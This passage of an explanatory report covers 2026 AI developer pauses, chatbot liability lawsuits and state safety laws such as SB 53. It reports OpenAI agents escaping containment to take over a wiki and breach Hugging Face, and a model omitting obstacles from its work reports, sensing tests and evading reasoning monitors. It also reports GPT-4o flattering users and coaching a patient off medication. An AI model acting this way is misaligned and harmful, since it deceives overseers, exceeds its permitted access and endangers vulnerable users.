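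OpenAI was also under pressure to launch. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) describes intense competition with Anthropic for business customers, and OpenAI was raising money at a valuation of $1.25 trillion. An impressive new flagship model would have helped with both, so holding one back in late September was a sacrifice, even though the model might have failed.

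OpenAI never released GPT-6.1 Astra and instead launched GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November, a few days before Anthropic's shares began trading. Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó GPT-6.2 y limitó su ayuda en ciberseguridad* (2026) reports that OpenAI tightened its limits on risky hacking requests and admitted that this makes the model less useful than GPT-6 Astra even for permitted security work. Before expanding its own staff's use of the model, OpenAI also built a central system that monitors its models' activity and can stop them.

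OpenAI shelved GPT-6.2 Astra's predecessor partly because of how it described its work. When GPT-6.2 Astra reports on its work, it leaves out the obstacles it met more often than GPT-6 Astra, the model already on sale. OpenAI says it is investigating why. The new model may still be much better than the shelved one, but it is odd that OpenAI released it even though it had got worse in this respect.

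*GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, by Mowshowitz (thezvi), quotes more of OpenAI's safety report. The new model did about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most tests of whether it behaves as intended, but it showed more signs of knowing when it was being tested, which makes the good results less reassuring. In some tests it was better at evading monitors that read its written reasoning, which were one of the main safeguards OpenAI had expanded after the Hugging Face breach. Mowshowitz credits OpenAI for reporting this plainly but doubts that its precautions would be enough when it mattered most.

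OpenAI missed its October launch because it shelved the model, which it replaced with one that had more restrictions. Only OpenAI can check whether the replacement is safer than the model it refused to sell.

### Did the commitments work, or did the incidents?

Some people see the pauses as proof that voluntary commitments can work. No court or regulator ordered OpenAI or Anthropic to pause. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, presented the August pause as keeping a promise, writing that the company had always said it would act if capabilities outran safety. OpenAI also disclosed Astra's hacking skills when it could have stayed quiet. The slowdown wasn't purely voluntary, because California can fine a developer that breaks its own framework. But Stelling and colleagues put the maximum fine at $1 million per violation, which is far less than the cost of delaying a flagship model.

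OpenAI also suspended access to a model that could work on a problem for a long time. According to OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026), some staff had been using the model when the company saw failures that its tests had missed. The suspension probably came before Hugging Face disclosed its breach, because OpenAI published this account on 20 July, only days after the disclosure, and had by then already built new tests from what it had learned.

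After the August pause, OpenAI also asked California to strengthen its law on frontier developers by requiring them to monitor models for serious incidents during training, according to OpenAI's *Pacing our model development*. This passes the test of whether a company ever supports making its own principles binding. The requirement would also benefit OpenAI commercially, since it already pays for this monitoring and its rivals would have to pay too.

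Others think that OpenAI acted because it got caught. Their best evidence is an incident before the Hugging Face breach, when a group of OpenAI's agents took over a disused German wiki. Nolan (2026) reports that unnamed employees said they had known about it for weeks, and that OpenAI confirmed it only after Reuters had published the story. In SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026), the company acknowledges that it had not told the public. Nobody has reported that OpenAI paused training because of the wiki. It did pause training after the Hugging Face breach, a similar incident under the same framework, which another company had made public.

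That comparison isn't perfect. Altman calls the Hugging Face breach the most severe event OpenAI has seen, and a company may reasonably do more about a break-in than about unwanted posts on a dead website. OpenAI may also have taken unannounced steps after the wiki incident.

By September, more than 1,000 people who work in technology had signed a petition asking the American government to support a coordinated slowdown, and Senator Bernie Sanders had written to the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta urging a pause. On 9 September Senator Richard Blumenthal asked OpenAI for a list of every incident in which its agents had escaped containment. Blumenthal (2026) quoted an OpenAI employee who had told *Time* that related incidents had been happening internally for a while. He wanted answers by 24 September, and OpenAI disclosed the incidents on federal websites the next day. Government investigations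 and the threat of lawsuits also gave its lawyers reasons to be cautious.

The timing of OpenAI's pause doesn't show whether the company was sincere about safety, because a sincere company and a cynical one would both have paused after the Hugging Face breach. The breach embarrassed OpenAI, but the company also learned from it that its safeguards were weaker than it had thought.

Better evidence comes from cases where only the company knew the bad news. OpenAI's record in these cases is mixed. When it found that Astra might be Critical, it said so and slowed down, but when its agents took over the wiki, it said nothing until a journalist reported it. One difference is that the framework had a threshold for hacking ability and specified what OpenAI should do when a model reached it. Its thresholds were about what a model can do, so an agent misbehaving on somebody else's website didn't cross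 one. The written commitment seems to have worked for the kind of event it named, while OpenAI responded to other events mostly because of publicity.

OpenAI has since introduced a process for tracking, investigating and disclosing unexpected behaviour in its models. It has also told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity linked to its agents. It expects to "hit pause" again as new problems appear. If it keeps publishing incidents that nobody else has noticed, outsiders can check whether it pauses after those too.

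## What legal liability adds to a voluntary commitment

A developer that breaks its own safety policy usually faces only criticism. But if someone gets hurt, that person or their family can sue, and a court can order the developer to hand over internal documents and pay damages. Such suits are becoming more common. *How does the First Amendment govern liability for AI?*, published by the American free-speech group FIRE, cites a tracker of nearly 100 liability cases against AI developers. Most are at an early stage, and several basic legal questions are still open.

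### What a claimant has to prove

A claimant in negligence has to prove that the developer owed her a duty of care, that it was careless, that its carelessness caused her injury, and that the law compensates that kind of injury. Reasonable care depends on how likely and how serious the harm was, and on what it would have cost to prevent. A developer that skipped a cheap test for a known danger would probably be found careless, while one that missed a danger nobody had imagined probably would not.

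A statute can sometimes set the standard of care, because the doctrine of negligence per se lets a court treat breaking a safety law as carelessness. According to *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026), a post on the law professors' blog The Volokh Conspiracy, four of the first eight lawsuits in a group against OpenAI use this theory. They allege that ChatGPT broke California's criminal ban on deliberately helping or encouraging someone to commit suicide.

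In strict product liability, the claimant has to show a defect, such as a missing warning or a bad design, rather than carelessness. California has two tests for a bad design. Under the first, a design is defective if the product was less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect. The parents in *Raine v. OpenAI* rely on this test, according to *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* (2026), an article from a University of Minnesota law journal. The second test weighs the design's risks against its benefits. Once the claimant has shown that the design caused her injury, the maker has to prove that the benefits were greater. This helps claimants a good deal, because the maker has the test results.

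Liability works differently for AI agents, which act on a user's behalf. Suppose a firm asks an agent to tidy its records and the agent wipes a customer database. Most American courts don't allow product liability claims for purely financial losses, so the firm would have to rely on its contract, which the developer wrote and which probably limits damages. In other ways the firm's case is simpler than one about a chatbot's advice. No human decision comes between the agent's action and the damage, and the developer can't easily describe deleting a database as speech. California has also ruled out the defence that the AI acted on its own. CNA's *OpenAI faces lawsuit in California court claiming chatbot gave advice* (2026) reports that the parents of Sam Nelson, a 19-year-old who died of an overdose, cite that law in their suit against OpenAI.

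### Whether a chatbot is a product

Courts developed strict liability for things like cars and water heaters. OpenAI describes ChatGPT in court filings as a "software based service", according to National Law Review's *The AI Reckoning Has Arrived* (2026). If judges agree, the strict liability claims against OpenAI will fail, and the families suing it will have to prove negligence.

The most important ruling so far came in *Garcia v. Character Technologies*. Megan Garcia sued after her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer, died by suicide in February 2024. He had spent months having intimate conversations with chatbots on Character.AI, an app that lets users talk to fictional characters. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida let most of her claims proceed. The judge treated the app as a product where the claims arose from its design, such as the lack of age checks, but not where they arose from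 ideas or expressions in the conversations. Chambers' *Product Liability and Safety 2026* (2026), a guide for lawyers, describes this as a distinction between how the system works and the content of particular messages.

In his blog post *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed* (2025), law professor Eric Goldman calls the distinction nonsensical because nobody can discuss an app's defects without discussing what the app does. His objection holds for only some defects. A court can decide whether an app should have checked ages without reading any messages. But the suits over GPT-4o complain about a chatbot that flattered and agreed with vulnerable people, and flattery consists of what the chatbot says.

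The judge also let Garcia sue Google, which she alleged had helped build the model and adapt it to the app. Goldman worries that the ruling would make any company that supplies a model liable for other people's products. It is narrower than that, because it relied on Google's alleged close involvement and would not have covered a company that merely published similar technology.

Legislators could settle whether AI chatbots count as products. Legal 500's *New Jersey Bill Would Treat AI Chatbots As Products* (2026) describes a bill that would apply strict liability to chatbots, including customer service assistants. The bill was still in committee in November. Claimants can also win without an answer to that question. In March 2026, a California jury found Meta and YouTube negligent in designing addictive features that harmed young users, according to SCOCAblog's *The platform is the product*,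 which argues that California's courts should treat such features as products too.

### Free speech

Developers argue that the First Amendment to the US Constitution protects a chatbot's words as speech. In 1988 two mushroom hunters needed liver transplants after relying on an encyclopedia that wrongly described a poisonous species as safe. A federal appeals court refused to hold the publisher liable, partly because liability would stop authors from writing about anything risky. The Foundation for Individual Rights and Expression (FIRE) expects developers facing similar claims to stop their chatbots from answering useful questions about health or home repairs. It grants that a chatbot acting as a companion or an agent may deserve different treatment.

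AEI's *Free Speech or Culpable Conduct* reports that Character.AI, in its free speech defense, cited many earlier cases in which courts had dismissed claims over harmful speech, and also relied on its users' right to receive speech. The judge accepted that the company could invoke its users' rights, but said she was "not prepared" at that stage to hold that its output was speech. Goldman thinks she was plainly wrong and that Character.AI would have had a strong point on appeal. Garcia's case settled before any appeal, so the ruling is one trial judge's provisional view and doesn't bind other courts.

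Section 230, the law that protects websites from liability for what their users post, will probably protect chatbot developers less, because they generate the text themselves. According to the National Law Review, a Section 230 defence is highly unlikely to succeed.

### Causation and the user's own conduct

Suicide has many causes, and courts have traditionally been reluctant to hold one person responsible for another's decision to die. A family that sues therefore has to show that the chatbot made a difference. The saved conversations are unusually good evidence, but either side can use them. Adam Raine was 16 when he died by suicide in 2025. His parents point to messages that they say validated his worst thoughts, while OpenAI says that ChatGPT directed him to seek help more than 100 times and that he tried to bypass its safeguards.

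OpenAI also argues that Adam's misuse of ChatGPT contributed to his death, according to Hindustan Times' *From murders to suicides*. A maker has to allow for misuse it can foresee, and it is easy to foresee that teenagers will get round a safeguard. OpenAI has acknowledged that its safeguards can degrade in long conversations. In California, a jury can reduce the damages in proportion to the user's share of the blame, so misuse may reduce the award without defeating the claim.

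A chatbot may also harm people who never used it. Stein-Erik Soelberg killed his mother and then himself in August 2025, and both estates say that ChatGPT had fed his delusions. In another group of cases, relatives of people killed in the 2025 shooting at Florida State University blame ChatGPT for helping the accused gunman. Field (2026), in *OpenAI Asserts ChatGPT Not Liable For 'Third Party' Crime*, reports that OpenAI asked a judge in October to dismiss three of these suits. OpenAI argues that a chatbot isn't liable when a criminal uses factual information, and that ChatGPT isn't a product. The first argument is strong if the gunman could have found the same information in a library, but weaker if the chatbot helped him to plan.

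### Allegations, rulings and settlements

In the main cases so far, judges have decided whether claims may proceed and where, but not whether the chatbot caused a death.

| Case | What the claimants allege | What a court has decided | Latest known position |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Garcia v. Character Technologies* | The app drew a 14-year-old into dependence and had no adequate safeguards | In May 2025, that most claims could proceed | Settled in January 2026 on undisclosed terms |
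| *Raine v. OpenAI* | ChatGPT encouraged a 16-year-old's suicidal thinking | In February 2026, that the case should join the coordinated group | OpenAI denies liability |
| Coordinated ChatGPT cases | ChatGPT was defective and fostered dependence, delusion and suicide | That the cases should proceed together | Lawyers were still filing suits to join the group in October 2026 |
| Soelberg's estate | ChatGPT encouraged the delusions that led to two deaths | In April 2026, that the suit could run alongside a state case over his mother's death | Proceeding in federal court |
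| Eight US states | ChatGPT harmed users, including teenagers | No ruling reported | Reported in October 2026 |

*Character.AI and Google agree to settle lawsuits over teen mental health harms* (Duffy, 2026) reports that Garcia's settlement also covered Google and Character.AI's founders, and that the defendants settled four other cases in New York, Colorado and Texas at the same time. A settlement doesn't mean that the company was at fault, and it keeps the evidence private, so other developers learn only that Character.AI preferred paying to a trial. Character.AI filed for bankruptcy in October 2026, blaming "legal, regulatory, and operational headwinds" (Dupré, 2026, *Google-Tied AI Startup Once Valued at a Billion Dollars Declares Bankruptcy*). Anyone who still has a claim against it may have to share its remaining assets with other creditors.

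The coordinated cases concern ChatGPT, mostly the GPT-4o model that OpenAI withdrew in February 2026. On 3 February, San Francisco Superior Court's *Order Re: Petition for Coordination* (2026) grouped 12 suits and suspended them until a single judge could take over. OpenAI supported the grouping and Adam Raine's father opposed it. Coordination saves both sides from disclosing the same documents repeatedly, but it can delay a family whose case is nearly ready. In October, Tech Justice Law (2026), which represents several claimants, announced three more suits that it expected to join the group. One is over the death of 15-year-old Mathias Habib, and the claimants in the other two say that ChatGPT caused them to develop psychosis. This account comes from the claimants' lawyers and is one-sided, so it should be weighed against OpenAI's defence.

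Hindustan Times lists the states as Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia, and implies that they brought one suit. Black Enterprise's *OpenAI Sued After ChatGPT Allegedly Coached A User To Stop Seizure Medication* (2026) reports, citing Reuters, that they filed separately. State attorneys general usually sue under consumer protection laws, which let them seek penalties and court orders without proving that the product caused a particular death. They can also refuse a private settlement, while a bereaved family may badly need one.

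### Did the lawsuits change the products?

Character.AI announced new protections for minors within a day of Garcia's suit in October 2024. A year later it stopped under-18s from having open-ended conversations with its chatbots. The lawsuits very probably contributed, because the company faced several of them and had failed to get Garcia's dismissed. But in the weeks before the ban, California had also passed a law on companion chatbots, and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the American consumer protection regulator, had demanded information from the company. The ban was also a smaller sacrifice than it seems, because Character.AI said that minors were less than a tenth of its users. That figure may be too low, since a company that promises not to admit children may not look very hard for them.

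OpenAI published a post about its safeguards the day the Raines sued it in August 2025, and a week later it promised parental controls within a month. It had announced a few measures for distressed users earlier in August, so some of the work was already under way, but the suit probably sped up the rest.

OpenAI's retirement of GPT-4o is harder to explain. The company announced it on 29 January 2026, the day before the hearing on whether to group the cases. Its stated reason was that only about 0.1% of users still chose the model each day, which would be reason enough for a company short of computing power. However, OpenAI had brought the model back the previous August because paying customers loved it, and by January each week it stayed available risked another claim.

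None of these changes fully passes the test of constraining a company, because avoiding damages is a commercial motive. But the law creates that motive, even for companies that have made no voluntary commitment.

### A promise as evidence of what was possible

A company's documents can help a claimant prove that the company failed to take reasonable care. Suppose that Tarn, the invented medical AI company, breaks its policy by releasing a model that failed its dosage test, and a patient dies of an overdose. American courts generally treat a company's own rules as evidence and not as the legal standard, so the broken policy wouldn't settle the case. But the jury would learn that Tarn knew about the danger, had a way to detect it and thought the precaution reasonable enough to announce.

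Bowen Wan's parents use a published policy in a new way in their complaint over her death, filed in San Francisco on 27 October 2026. Wan was 31, had epilepsy, and worried that her medication was affecting her speech in job interviews. Her parents allege that GPT-4o gave her a schedule that cut her daily dose from 400 milligrams to zero in about 25 days, and encouraged her to hide this from her doctors. She died in February. Rai reports in *Chinese parents sue OpenAI over daughter's death linked to ChatGPT advice* that *The New York Times* reviewed more than 270,000 of her messages with ChatGPT and found that she had raised concerns about the reduction at least 158 times.

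The complaint cites OpenAI's policy document, the Model Spec. According to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Faces Wrongful Death Lawsuit After ChatGPT Coached Epilepsy Patient off Medication*, the Model Spec makes refusing to reproduce copyrighted text a firm rule that users can't override, but gives its guidance on regulated medical advice lower authority. The family's lawyers argue that OpenAI knew how to build a firm limit and should have built one for prescriptions.

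The comparison is good evidence that OpenAI could have written such a rule, but weaker evidence that the rule would have saved Wan, since the Model Spec also told models not to flatter people and GPT-4o flattered them anyway. OpenAI can also argue that banning medical advice would hurt the many people who benefit from it, and it reports that more than 300 million people ask ChatGPT about health every week. That argument hardly applies to a narrower ban on planning someone's withdrawal from an anti-seizure drug without a doctor. OpenAI has replied publicly that the model is no longer available and that newer ones are better at recognising urgent situations. According to City News Service's *Parents Sue OpenAI After Daughter Dies During ChatGPT-Advised Drug Taper*, the suit alleges negligence, defective design and practising medicine without a licence, and no court has ruled on it.

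A promise can also create a legal duty. Under a long-standing rule in American law, someone who undertakes to protect another person can be liable for doing so carelessly if people relied on that protection. OpenAI now offers alerts to parents if their child discusses self-harm. If a parent stopped checking a child's phone because of the alerts, and one failed through OpenAI's carelessness, the family would have a stronger claim than if OpenAI had never offered them.

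### A promise as a statement to consumers and investors

A false promise can be unlawful even if nobody is injured. In 1998 Marc Kasky, a Californian activist, sued Nike over its public claims about working conditions in the Asian factories that made its shoes. He said the claims were false and broke California's laws on advertising and unfair competition. Nike replied that the First Amendment protected its claims because they were part of a public debate. In 2002 California's Supreme Court ruled against Nike, because the company was making factual claims about its own business to potential customers. The US Supreme Court agreed to hear the case but dismissed it without deciding the First Amendment question. Nike settled for $1.5 million, and no court decided whether its claims were false.

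An AI company's statements about its testing look much like the statements about factory conditions that led the activist Marc Kasky to sue Nike. But in 2004 Californian voters limited suits like his to people who had lost money or property because of the practice in question. A subscriber who bought a chatbot because of a false safety claim might qualify, but an activist like Kasky would not.

The FTC can act against any statement that is likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that matters to their choice, without proving that the company meant to deceive or that anyone was hurt. It usually can't fine a company for a first deception, but it can obtain an order, and breaking the order is expensive. In a rare case of a voluntary promise leading to a large penalty, Facebook settled charges in 2012 that it had misled users about privacy, then paid $5 billion in 2019 for breaching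 the resulting order.

Reuters reported on 30 September 2026 that an FTC official had confirmed an industry-wide investigation covering Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI developers. The investigation may end without charges. If the FTC looks at safety promises, it could use documents to disprove a claim such as "we test every model for this danger", but "we aim to test" is false only if the company never meant to try. People choosing a chatbot may also care less about a promise on biological weapons than about one on how the chatbot treats children, although the FTC presumes that any express claim matters to buyers.

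Investors can also sue over safety claims. In 2010 an explosion at a Massey Energy coal mine in West Virginia killed 29 people. Investors sued because the company had praised its own safety record, and the case settled for $265 million. Anthropic's listing in November 2026 exposed it to this kind of claim. People who bought shares in the offering can sue over an important misstatement in the prospectus without proving that Anthropic intended it. For later statements, they must show that the company knew or recklessly ignored the truth. These suits protect the public only indirectly, because the compensation goes to shareholders, and only if the share price falls when the truth comes out. The prospectus also describes Anthropic's risks at length, which makes it harder to accuse the company of hiding them.

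### Would companies simply promise less?

If lawyers can quote a safety policy in court, a prudent company might publish a vaguer one or none at all. OpenAI disclosed in 2025 that 0.15% of its users each week have conversations with explicit signs of potential suicidal planning or intent. The disclosure was valuable to researchers, but it also helps families trying to prove that OpenAI could foresee the danger. The Wan complaint gives OpenAI a similar reason to publish less detail about which of its rules are firm.

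The objection that liability discourages voluntary commitments is much stronger for what companies publish than for what they do. If OpenAI deleted the copyright rule from its public document, a claimant's lawyers could still obtain the internal version, and would ask why the company had removed the rule. They could also cite precautions taken by other companies. In a 1932 case, a tug owner was held liable for not having radios that could receive storm warnings, even though most tugs didn't carry them, because the radios were cheap and some tugs did. Lawyers could similarly cite Anthropic's filters for weapons questions as evidence of what a rival could have done.

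American law also deals with a version of this problem, the fear that fixing a product will look like an admission. Federal courts don't let claimants use a later improvement to prove that the earlier version was defective. California's courts follow that rule in negligence but not in strict product liability. The state's Supreme Court reasoned in 1974 that a mass manufacturer won't leave a dangerous product unrepaired just to keep evidence from one claimant, because doing so would expose it to many more claims. This reasoning applies well to fixing a chatbot with hundreds of millions of users, but not to publishing a policy, because a company can take a precaution without announcing it.

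Legal liability for voluntary commitments is likely to reduce the information companies publish, and cautious lawyers may already be responsible for some of the weak wording in current frameworks. Anthropic gave no legal reason when it loosened its policy in February 2026, but a company would be unlikely to disclose one. Customers, recruits and governments still reward companies for specific promises, and a company can limit its legal risk by describing accurately what it does. A law requiring every developer to publish its policy would remove the advantage of not publishing one.

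### The EU's new rules

The European Union's new Product Liability Directive settles several questions that American courts are still debating. It replaces a 1985 directive and applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. It treats software, explicitly including AI systems, as a product, whether the software runs on the customer's device or in the cloud. It exempts free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity.

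The claimant still has to prove a defect, an injury and a causal link, but the directive makes this easier. If she makes a plausible case, a court can order the company to disclose relevant evidence. If the company refuses, the court presumes that the product was defective. The court also presumes a defect if the product did not comply with a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent that kind of harm. If the technology makes proof excessively difficult, she only has to show that a defect or a causal link is likely, and the company then has to disprove it. In the Wan case, that could mean the family does not have to explain how the model's training led it to recommend the schedule.

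Compensation covers death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to private property, and loss of data not used for work. So it could cover a teenager's chatbot-related depression, but not a firm's lost database. A company can't exclude this liability in its terms of service. It also stays liable for defects that arise after the sale from its own updates or from its failure to supply a necessary security update.

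A product is defective if it isn't as safe as people are entitled to expect, and judges consider how the company presented it, including in public statements. A developer that advertises its assistant as safe for teenagers therefore raises the standard it has to meet. A later, better version doesn't by itself prove that the earlier one was defective, so developers have less reason to fear that improving a product will expose them to liability for the old version.

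The directive doesn't entirely remove the problem of speech, because its preamble says that information is not a product. In 2021 the EU's highest court considered an Austrian newspaper that had told readers to leave grated horseradish on their skin for two to five hours, when it should have said minutes. A reader suffered a toxic reaction, and the court held that the newspaper wasn't a defective product, much as the American court had decided about the mushroom book. European judges will have to decide whether a chatbot's bad advice is also just information, as its developer will argue. Claimants can reply that the directive names AI systems as products and that a chatbot produces its advice itself, for one person.

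EU countries have to write the directive into their own law by 9 December 2026. Governments have moved at different speeds. Germany's cabinet approved a bill in December 2025, and the EU's legal database lists the measures each country has reported. If a country is late, an injured person generally can't rely on the directive itself against a private company. She may have to use the old national law, which courts must interpret in line with the directive as far as they can.

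National laws will also differ on a defence that matters for AI. The directive lets a company escape liability if nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time, but countries may remove this defence, as Finland and Luxembourg did under the 1985 rules. If those two countries keep that position, a developer there will be liable for harm from defects that no test could have found, while one in most other countries may not be.

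A model launched in Europe in November 2026 probably stays under the old liability rules until the developer changes it substantially, so two users of the same company's chatbots could have different rights. The European Commission withdrew a companion proposal in 2025 that would have made negligence claims over AI easier to prove. Claims outside the directive, such as those for a firm's financial losses, still depend on each country's ordinary law.

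## What regulatory duties add to a voluntary commitment

Regulatory duties apply before anybody gets hurt, unlike most claims for damages. California, New York, Illinois and the European Union have placed such duties on the developers of the most capable AI models. The American laws mostly enforce the safety frameworks that companies were already writing voluntarily, so the laws can only be as strict as the companies' own promises.

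### Publish it and follow it

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53, took effect in January 2026. It covers developers that train a general-purpose model with more than 10^26 computing operations, counting any later fine-tuning (California Legislature, *Senate Bill No. 53*, 2025). It places the heaviest duties on large developers, whose revenue, including affiliates', exceeded $500 million in the previous year.

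A large developer must write, publish and comply with a framework that describes how it approaches ten subjects, including the thresholds it uses to spot dangerous capabilities, its safeguards, its use of outside assessors, the security of its model weights and the risks of using its models internally. The statute doesn't say where any threshold should be or what a company must do when a model crosses it, so even a developer with lax standards can comply if it follows its own framework.

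Suppose a developer writes that it won't release a model that fails a test of whether it helps people make biological weapons. Before 2026, it could have released a failed model and suffered only bad publicity. Now the state's attorney general can take it to court for doing so. But if the developer had written only that it would "consider" the test result before release, it could release the model after considering the result and still comply with the law.

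The developer can also change its framework. It must review the text at least once a year and publish any important change, with a justification, within 30 days. Read literally, this lets a company loosen a threshold, launch a model the next day and publish the change and its justification weeks later, though the attorney general could argue that only the published version counts. Anthropic's own rule is stricter because it requires the company to publish a new version of its policy by the day it takes effect.

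When a large developer launches a new model, it must publish a report summarising its risk assessments, their results and the extent to which outside evaluators took part. It may redact trade secrets and security details if it explains why. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule, it must also send the California Office of Emergency Services a summary of the risks from its internal use of models.

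SB 53 also bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, or about whether a large developer is following its framework. A company has a defence if its statement was reasonable at the time and made in good faith. The attorney general doesn't have to show that a customer lost money because of the statement, whereas a private claimant under California's advertising laws must show such a loss.

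These duties apply only to catastrophic risk, which the statute defines as a risk that one incident will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or destroy more than $1 billion of property. The incident must also involve expert help with a weapon of mass destruction, an unsupervised cyberattack or serious crime, or a model escaping control. This definition excludes the deaths in the ChatGPT lawsuits, which happened one at a time. It also excludes the dangers of Wren, the invented companion chatbot, even if Wren used a model from one of the largest developers.

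The maximum penalty under California's AI safety law is $1 million per violation, and only the attorney general can seek it. *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* (Winshell, 2025) reports that legislators weakened the bill after the technology industry lobbied them.

### Reporting incidents, and staff who report their employer

A developer has 15 days to tell the Office of Emergency Services about a "critical safety incident". If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, it has 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority, such as the police. Four kinds of event count:

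- someone gets unauthorised access to a model's weights, and this leads to death or injury;
- a catastrophic risk actually causes harm;
- a developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury;
- a model deceives its developer to get round controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's systems in July 2026, nobody was injured and the damage was far below $1 billion. Of the descriptions of a reportable incident in California's AI safety law, only the fourth comes close to covering the attack. Whether it applies depends on whether the agents deceived OpenAI itself and how much the episode raised the risk of a catastrophe. *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reports that the state said the attack didn't meet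 the reporting threshold. A near miss can warn a regulator before anyone is hurt, but this law mostly requires reports only after injuries.

The public won't see the reports, which are exempt from California's public records law. The state will publish only anonymised totals, starting in 2027. Secrecy is reasonable because a detailed account of a break-in could help the next attacker, but researchers won't be able to use anonymised totals to compare developers as they compared chemical plants.

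SB 53 gives employees more protection. A developer can't punish a covered employee for telling the attorney general, a federal authority or a responsible manager about a breach of the Act or a substantial danger from catastrophic risk. Large developers must run an anonymous reporting channel, send monthly updates to the person who made the report and show the reports to directors every quarter. If an employee proves that a report contributed to her dismissal, the company has to show by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed her anyway. A court can also order a temporary remedy while the case continues.

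A "covered" employee is one whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer on the product team who notices that a colleague has skipped a test probably doesn't qualify. California's general whistleblower law still protects her, as it does any employee who reports a breach of the law to the authorities, but it is harder to use for reporting a danger that breaks no law. Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, blames late amendments for narrowing who qualifies. The protection also doesn't cover disclosures to journalists, through which outsiders learned of several of OpenAI's problems.

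### The first allegation of a breach

In February 2026, weeks after California's SB 53 took effect, the Midas Project, a group that monitors AI companies, accused OpenAI of violating the law. OpenAI had just released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model and the first it had classed as High risk for hacking. The Midas Project argued that OpenAI's framework required special safeguards to stop such a model from deceiving people or sabotaging research, and that OpenAI appeared to have launched it without them (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*).

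OpenAI replied that the framework's wording was ambiguous and that it had meant to require the safeguards only if the model could also work independently for long periods. It had given this explanation in the safety report it published with the model. OpenAI admitted that it had no definitive way to measure long-range autonomy, and relied on substitute tests and the judgement of its own experts. The Midas Project answered that OpenAI's previous, weaker model had already led the world in completing long tasks alone, and that the company should have clarified any ambiguity before the launch.

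The argument shows why a company's own text can be hard to enforce. The company knows what it meant and can explain the wording in a later document, when a model is ready for release. If "we meant something narrower" is an acceptable answer, companies benefit from vague drafting. A court could treat the explanation as an important change to the framework, which would at least trigger the duty to publish and justify it. Tyler Johnston, the Midas Project's founder, called the alleged breach especially embarrassing because the law requires so little of companies. The attorney general's office would neither confirm nor deny an investigation.

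### California's lawsuit against OpenAI

After the Hugging Face attack, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, announced a formal investigation in August. His office announced at the end of September that he had demanded information from OpenAI (California Attorney General's Office, 2026, *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*), and on 16 November he sued.

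The lawsuit relies on laws written long before AI companies existed. The title page of the California Attorney General's Office's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the state's Unfair Competition Law and its public nuisance law, which lets the state act against conduct that endangers the community. The page doesn't cite SB 53, which could still matter because the Unfair Competition Law covers business practices that break other laws. But Bonta evidently saw a stronger case in the older statutes.

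The complaint alleges that OpenAI knowingly developed dangerous models without adequate safeguards or monitoring, while assuring the public that it tested them under strict control. It also claims that in the weeks before the attack, OpenAI ignored or missed signs that its agents had escaped the testing environment. CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* quotes Bonta saying the attack was one of 80 known incidents. OpenAI answers that the suit singles it out for a problem every major developer has found, and points to the technical reports and new safeguards it has since published. No court has ruled on the claims.

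The Associated Press's *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) reports that Bonta wants a judge to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up any profits from them. Such an order could matter far more than a $1 million penalty because it could govern how OpenAI trains and tests unreleased models. But it would apply to only one company, after one attack, and could take years to arrive.

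### New York and Illinois

New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, closely follows SB 53 but is stricter in a few details. Developers have 72 hours to report a safety incident instead of 15 days, a new office within the state's financial regulator will oversee them, and the maximum penalty is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

The version that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 would have forbidden developers to release a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated amendments that removed this ban and brought the law close to California's SB 53, which relies on disclosure. California's legislature had passed a similar ban in 2024, in SB 1047, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it and later signed SB 53. Pho reports that eight of California's members of Congress had intervened over SB 1047,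 and that Scott Wiener, who wrote both bills, thinks Newsom should have signed it.

Illinois's SB 315 adds outside checks by requiring annual audits from 2028. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) groups it with the other two laws as legislation on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. If an auditor can only compare a company's conduct with the company's own framework, a company that follows a weak framework will get a clean report as easily as one that follows a strong framework. The audit would still catch a developer that published a demanding policy and ignored it, which is the failure outsiders find hardest to see.

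### What an audit is worth in court

California has begun to regulate AI auditors through two laws that Newsom signed on 9 September 2026, according to Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors*. From 2029, AB 1405 requires anyone who sells audits of AI companies' compliance with state law to register with the state. Auditors can't have interests that would impair their objectivity, check their own earlier work, or assign anyone to an audit who had major responsibility for its subject at the company within the past 12 months. SB 813 creates a higher, voluntary tier of government-approved auditors, called independent verification organisations.

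Neither law requires a developer to hire an auditor. The audits that AB 1405 covers examine "internal controls, processes, or systems". Responsible Care's audits examined similar things and had no measurable effect. But the independence rules are better than those in the White House Accord, under which companies are to hire outside auditors with no comparable law on who qualifies.

Developers might volunteer for an audit to gain protection from lawsuits. An early draft of SB 813 would have given certified developers a defence against injury claims, and critics objected that companies could buy immunity by paying their own auditors. Mondaq describes the enacted law more modestly, as providing that an audit can help mitigate legal liability. That wording doesn't specify whether an audit would help a developer a little or a lot in court.

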